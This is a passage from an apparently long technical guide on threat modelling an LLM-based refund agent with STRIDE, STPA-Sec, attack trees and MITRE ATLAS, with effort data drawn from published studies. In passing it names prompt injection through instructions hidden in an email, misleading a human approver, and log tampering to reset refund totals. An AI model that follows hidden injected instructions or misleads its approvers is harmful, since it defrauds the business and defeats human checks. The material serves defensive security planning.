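2. Draw the control structure. Include training, updates and the people who approve things, as well as the running system.
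3. Find the unsafe commands, and keep causes out of that table.
4. For the most harmful commands, mark every part that could influence them. Go through STRIDE and a catalogue on those parts and the data flows between them.
5. Write loss scenarios that include both the attack and the missing check that lets it succeed.
6. Draw attack trees for the worst scenarios, and use them to decide which defence to build first.

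Suppose the analyst studying the refund agent picks the misled approver. The parts that can influence the approval are the customer, the approver, the agent, the order records, the email, the order lookup and the summary. They account for 22 of the 43 cells in the STRIDE chart, so the analyst can put off the other 21.

This order can go wrong in the other half, which includes the payment log. The log seems harmless because nobody reads it. But once the shop fixes the five-lamp problem by having the payment tool add up earlier refunds, the tool relies on the log, and an employee who deletes entries can reset a friend's total to zero. The analyst therefore has to mark the parts again after every change to the design, including changes meant to improve security.

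Because STPA-Sec starts with losses, it also overlooks any loss that nobody thinks of. An owner who doesn't regard the model as valuable won't list its theft, and the later steps won't correct this, because they cover only parts that can cause a listed loss. The starting point mattered in the boat study, where Torkildson and his co-authors found more safety risks by starting with security. Skimming a catalogue before settling the losses would probably capture some of that benefit, as would checking all the remaining parts before launch.

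The last step is also risky, because the analyst decides which scenarios are worst before estimating how hard they are to carry out. Ranked by dollar value, the $3,000 television comes before the $1,000 of lamps. An analyst with time for only one narrow tree would draw it for the television, and might never notice that the lamps take an attacker five hours instead of nine. Roughly estimating the attacker's effort for every scenario before drawing any trees would help prevent this.

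## What each method costs in time and expertise

No published comparison on an ML system appears to record hours for both STPA-Sec and a rival method. Ghosh gave none for his object classifier. The closest comparison, by Qi and colleagues, doesn't help someone choose between STPA-Sec and STRIDE, because it compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, their own extension, which adds the development of an ML system to the control structure. They found more hazards, causes and mitigations with DeepSTPA, but it took longer and was more complex.

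Estimates of the time and expertise these methods require have to combine separate studies of each method, nearly all of which were done on systems without ML. The data on STRIDE is by far the best.

### STRIDE in the classroom

Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE per element to an online newspaper publishing system. The main results come from the first 41, who worked in ten teams. These students first had three lectures of 2.5 hours each, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly get two hours of training at most. The average team spent 25.1 person-hours on a diagram of about 14 elements, and half of that time was spent writing up the threats.

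On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, submitted 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 if the hours include the write-up.

The missed threats are those in STRIDE's own threat trees that applied to the system but that the team didn't mention. The teams therefore overlooked nearly two-thirds of the applicable threats on a checklist they had in front of them. Threats outside the checklist don't count as misses, so the teams' recall against all real attacks was probably lower.

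One team found 53 correct threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the difficulty of finding threats as normal, but teams that rated it harder tended to find more correct ones, so an analyst who finds STRIDE easy may be overlooking many threats.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with some security already built in. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements and their time averaged 73.75 hours per team, but they found only 0.5 correct threats per hour of searching. They spent about two-thirds of their time searching, so each team found roughly 25 correct threats, hardly more than the earlier teams found in a third of the hours. One likely reason is that all the teams wrote down each kind of threat once instead of repeating it for every element. With only four teams, the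 drop in the hourly rate was not statistically significant.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested STRIDE per element against STRIDE per interaction with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45. Neither study found a significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. Per element did slightly better on both measures in the original and slightly worse in the replication. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent and could not show that they were, so there may be a real difference that the samples were too small to detect. The original study did find a significant difference in recall.

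### Ranking assets before looking for threats

Professionals have tried STRIDE under similar conditions. For *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues worked with two automotive companies. A truck maker analysed a system for updating truck software through a phone app, and a developer of autonomous driving analysed a test rig. In each company, one team used STRIDE per element and another used eSTRIDE, a "risk-first" variant.

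An eSTRIDE team ranks the assets before it looks for threats. Protecting the truck's software update from alteration is a high priority, but keeping it secret is a low one. The team therefore follows the update from the server to the truck, looking for tampering and skipping information disclosure.

The studies measured time differently. Scandariato and colleagues counted person-hours, while the others timed whole teams. The table converts everything to person-hours, assuming four people per team in the 2018 experiment:

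| Teams | Variant | Person-hours per team | Correct threats | Correct threats per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Scandariato and colleagues | Per element | 25.1 | 21.1 | 0.8 |
| Students, Tuma and Scandariato | Per element | 14.0 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| Students, Tuma and Scandariato | Per interaction | 15.8 | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Students, Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | 4.5 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Students, Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | 3.8 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
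| Truck maker | Per element | 11.5 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Truck maker | Risk-first | 20.7 | 13 | 0.6 |
| Autonomous driving company | Per element | 21.0 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Autonomous driving company | Risk-first | 17.3 | 32 | 1.9 |

The rates are close even though the systems and people differ greatly. It is reasonable to plan on one or two correct threats per person-hour for STRIDE by hand, at least for a first pass.

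Tuma and colleagues report that the two variants gave similar numbers of threats per hour but that the risk-first teams found about twice as many high-priority threats, with eight against four at the truck maker and 15 against six at the other company. The truck maker's risk-first team had a fourth member, a trainee, and worked for 5 hours 10 minutes instead of 3 hours 50, so its two teams found high-priority threats at almost the same rate per person-hour (0.39 and 0.35). At the other company, the risk-first team was about three times as fast.

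The risk-first team at the truck maker didn't find serious threats sooner, either. It spent 2 hours 20 minutes adding priorities and other details to its diagram, and by then the other team had found several. At the autonomous driving company, the plain STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the risk-first team missed. Tuma and colleagues had also devised eSTRIDE, and they made the final judgement on which threats were high priority, checking unclear cases with the companies.

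This result makes it more plausible that starting from losses directs attention to serious attacks, because STPA-Sec analysts also decide what matters before looking for attacks. But it can't be used to estimate how many hours STPA-Sec takes. The eSTRIDE teams still used a data-flow diagram and the six STRIDE types, and they saved time by skipping cells, whereas an STPA-Sec analyst draws a different diagram and normally checks every command.

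The study is more useful on expertise. The truck maker's team had security experience, and 73% of the priorities it gave its threats matched the researchers', compared with 32% for the novices at the other company. The novices found more than three times as many correct threats, but they had more time and analysed a different system. Beginners can apparently use STRIDE to find threats, but someone more experienced should decide which ones to fix first.

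### Attack trees and misuse cases

Experiments on attack trees mostly compare them with misuse cases, in which the analyst goes through a system's functions and works out how someone could abuse each one. In an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre (2009), 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. According to Scandariato and colleagues, however, Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct. The extra threats could therefore have been mistakes.

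Someone also has to read the finished tree. Gerritse showed 36 participants the same attacks as graphs and as trees with defences added. Participants more often found the trees clearer for identifying the attacker's main goal, but in a complicated scenario they listed attack paths more completely from the graph. A manager may therefore prefer the tree, while an engineer checking that no path remains open may do better with a graph.

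Drawing an attack tree takes more knowledge than reading one. Sonderen (2019) writes in *A Manual for Attack Trees* that the designer needs detailed knowledge of both attack trees and the system. Records of how many hours it takes to draw a tree by hand are hard to find.

### The few figures for STPA

The clearest effort figure for STPA comes from safety work on the US missile defence system in 2006. According to Kim's slides on applying STPA to subsea equipment, two people spent three months on the analysis and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. Six person-months is roughly 1,000 hours. This isn't directly comparable with the 25 hours for STRIDE, because the missile defence system is vastly larger than the student exercise. The slides also don't include the number of control actions, so we can't calculate the hours spent on each.

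In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman et al. analysed a small system, a car's collision avoidance system with three controllers, and identified 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step. They judged the effort "moderate", which is too vague to budget from. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) then analysed the same system with failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA), in which engineers work out how each part could fail, and got similar results.

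The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, makes a much stronger claim, that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods in many comparisons. But Leveson is judging her own method, and the comparisons were with fault trees, FMEA and other safety techniques, which can be very laborious. STPA could easily take less time and money than those and still take more than STRIDE.

STPA also seems to take longer to learn than STRIDE. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which staff from aviation regulators and NASA learned STPA through technical meetings, workshops and individual assignments. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They later found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. The automotive teams got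 three to five hours of training before they started on STRIDE. A security team with no safety background should probably plan for several days of STPA training, plus help from someone who has done it before.

### How the work grows with the system

Suppose the shop also lets its refund agent send replacement goods. This adds a warehouse tool, a shipping log and two data flows: the agent's call to the tool and the tool's entry in the log.

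| Method | How to count the checks | Refund agent | With replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE per element | 2 × outside parties + 6 × processes + 3 × data stores + 3 × data flows | 43 | 58 |
| STPA-Sec | 4 × commands | 16 | 20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 170 techniques × parts, not counting data flows | 170 × 6 = 1,020 | 170 × 8 = 1,360 |

An analyst can dismiss most ATLAS entries in seconds, and many of these need checking only once for the whole system. Most STRIDE cells take a few minutes. An STPA-Sec cell can take an hour because the analyst still has to write loss scenarios for it.

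The new command also takes more work in STPA-Sec than filling in its four cells. A customer could now get both a refund and a replacement for the same broken lamp, although each would be reasonable on its own. To find this problem, the analyst has to compare the new command with the old ones. The number of pairs grows from six with four commands to ten with five.

An attack tree grows quickly with depth. If every step has three alternatives, a tree with two levels below the root has 9 steps at its lowest level, and a tree with four has 81. Real trees grow more slowly because analysts stop at steps that are already concrete, but each additional attacker goal needs its own tree.

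For systems with several agents, the arrangement matters more than the number. Here each agent is a process, and each pair of agents that communicate shares one data flow:

| Arrangement | STRIDE cells | STPA-Sec cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, one of which instructs the others | 42 | 16 |
| 10 agents, one of which instructs the others | 87 | 36 |
| 5 agents that can all instruct each other | 60 | 80 |
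| 10 agents that can all instruct each other | 195 | 360 |

STPA-Sec starts with the shorter table when the system has a clear chain of command. Otherwise, its table is the longer one and each cell takes more work to fill in. An engineer might reasonably see the extra work as a reason to redesign the system.

At the recorded rates, applying STRIDE to the original refund agent, which has 13 elements, would take roughly 4 to 23 person-hours. Automotive teams that used plain STRIDE needed about 0.3 to 0.4 person-hours per element, while students needed about 1.6 to 1.8, including a detailed write-up. No similar figure exists for an STPA-Sec command, so a team would have to time itself on the first few commands and extrapolate. A similar approach worked for STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues could predict a team's total hours quite well as 19 hours plus 2.6 times the hours it spent matching elements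 to threat types.

### Automated tools and the time to check them

Language models can now produce a first draft with any of these methods. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool in which ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also draws up the control structure, and if it leaves out a controller, the software creates no slots for that controller.

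The tool was run with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. These counts don't show how many were correct or near-duplicates. If an engineer needs five minutes to check each one, the shorter list takes under four hours and the longer one more than 15.

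Tetteh and colleagues list typical faults of such tools, including citations of safety standards that don't exist and requirements too vague to test. Their own tool scans for both. On 20 requests designed to provoke faults, adding 21 rules to the instructions raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%.

THREATFOREST, the tool by Leo and colleagues that draws attack trees from source code, produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each of seven sample applications. A panel of language models scored the threats, trees and mitigations at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1. The tool also matches attack steps to known techniques, mainly from ATT&CK, and the panel found 29% of these matches defensible. The matching software caused the low rate, since a single request to the same language model reached 63%. If each of the 240 steps has one match, an expert has to find and correct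 about 170 matches per application.

Grofsky (2025) reports that AegisShield, which combines STRIDE with ATT&CK, mapped threats to techniques with a much higher success rate of 85.4%. The two figures probably measure different things, because Grofsky seems to count any mapping as a success, whereas Leo and colleagues had the panel judge whether each match made sense. Grofsky also compared over 8,000 generated threats with 243 written by experts and found them similar in meaning. But a threat can closely resemble an expert's and still be wrong for the system, for example if an existing control already prevents it.

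STRIDE-GPT performs less well in tests against a manual analysis. Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, ran it on one institute's software with three models and four kinds of prompt. No combination came consistently close to the manual threat model across all six STRIDE types, although newer models produced more detailed results than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the payments study, STRIDE-GPT at least partly covered two-thirds of the listed threats.

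A tool with many false findings can still save time. Suppose it lists 100 threats, 40 of them valid, and an expert takes five minutes to judge each one. The expert gets 40 valid threats in a little over eight hours, or almost five per hour, compared with the one or two per hour that people find by hand. At five minutes per finding, the expert gets more than two valid threats per hour as long as more than one in six findings is valid.

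This calculation depends on the expert judging correctly in five minutes. Mbaka and Tuma pointed out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* that none of the earlier experiments they reviewed had examined how to help people make this judgement. The calculation also ignores the threats that the tool missed. An expert who spends the whole day checking a list has no time left to look for missing threats, and may not realise there are any. Leo and colleagues partly address this by stopping the tool at three points so that experts can correct it. At one of these points, the experts have to say which threats are missing.

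### Keeping the analysis up to date

According to Batista, OWASP advises repeating threat modelling whenever a system gets new features, its infrastructure changes or a security incident occurs. Agents change more often than that suggests, because a developer can alter one's behaviour by editing a sentence in its instructions. If a full analysis takes 20 person-hours and the shop edits the prompt every two weeks, redoing everything would take about 520 hours a year. In practice, the shop has to redo only the parts that a change affects:

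| Change to the refund agent | STRIDE | STPA-Sec | Attack tree | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language model | Recheck the agent's six cells | Recheck scenarios in which the model misreads something | Re-estimate steps that fool the model | Retest attacks on the model |
| New instructions in the prompt | Recheck the agent's six cells | Redo the agent's three commands | Re-estimate steps that depend on the instructions | Retest prompt injection |
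| New tool | Add elements and flows to the diagram | Add commands and compare them with the old ones | Add branches, and perhaps a new goal | Check the new parts |
| New ATLAS release | Look for new examples of each type | Look for new causes | Look for new ways to achieve a step | Check the new and changed entries |

The first two rows are easy to neglect because the diagrams stay the same. A new model might follow hidden instructions twice as often as the old one without changing the data-flow diagram. The attack tree would at least have a figure to correct, the 10 hours for hiding instructions in an email. Rerunning a set of test attacks after every change to the model or prompt is probably the easiest way to detect such differences, and the shop can automate it.

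Automation also makes redoing the analysis less work. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues records the model version, the settings and a fingerprint of the system description for each run. It can compare two analyses without calling a model again, so an engineer could review only the entries that changed. The engineer should use the same model to do the analysis in both runs, because switching from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4 could add more than a hundred unsafe control actions to the list without any change to the system.
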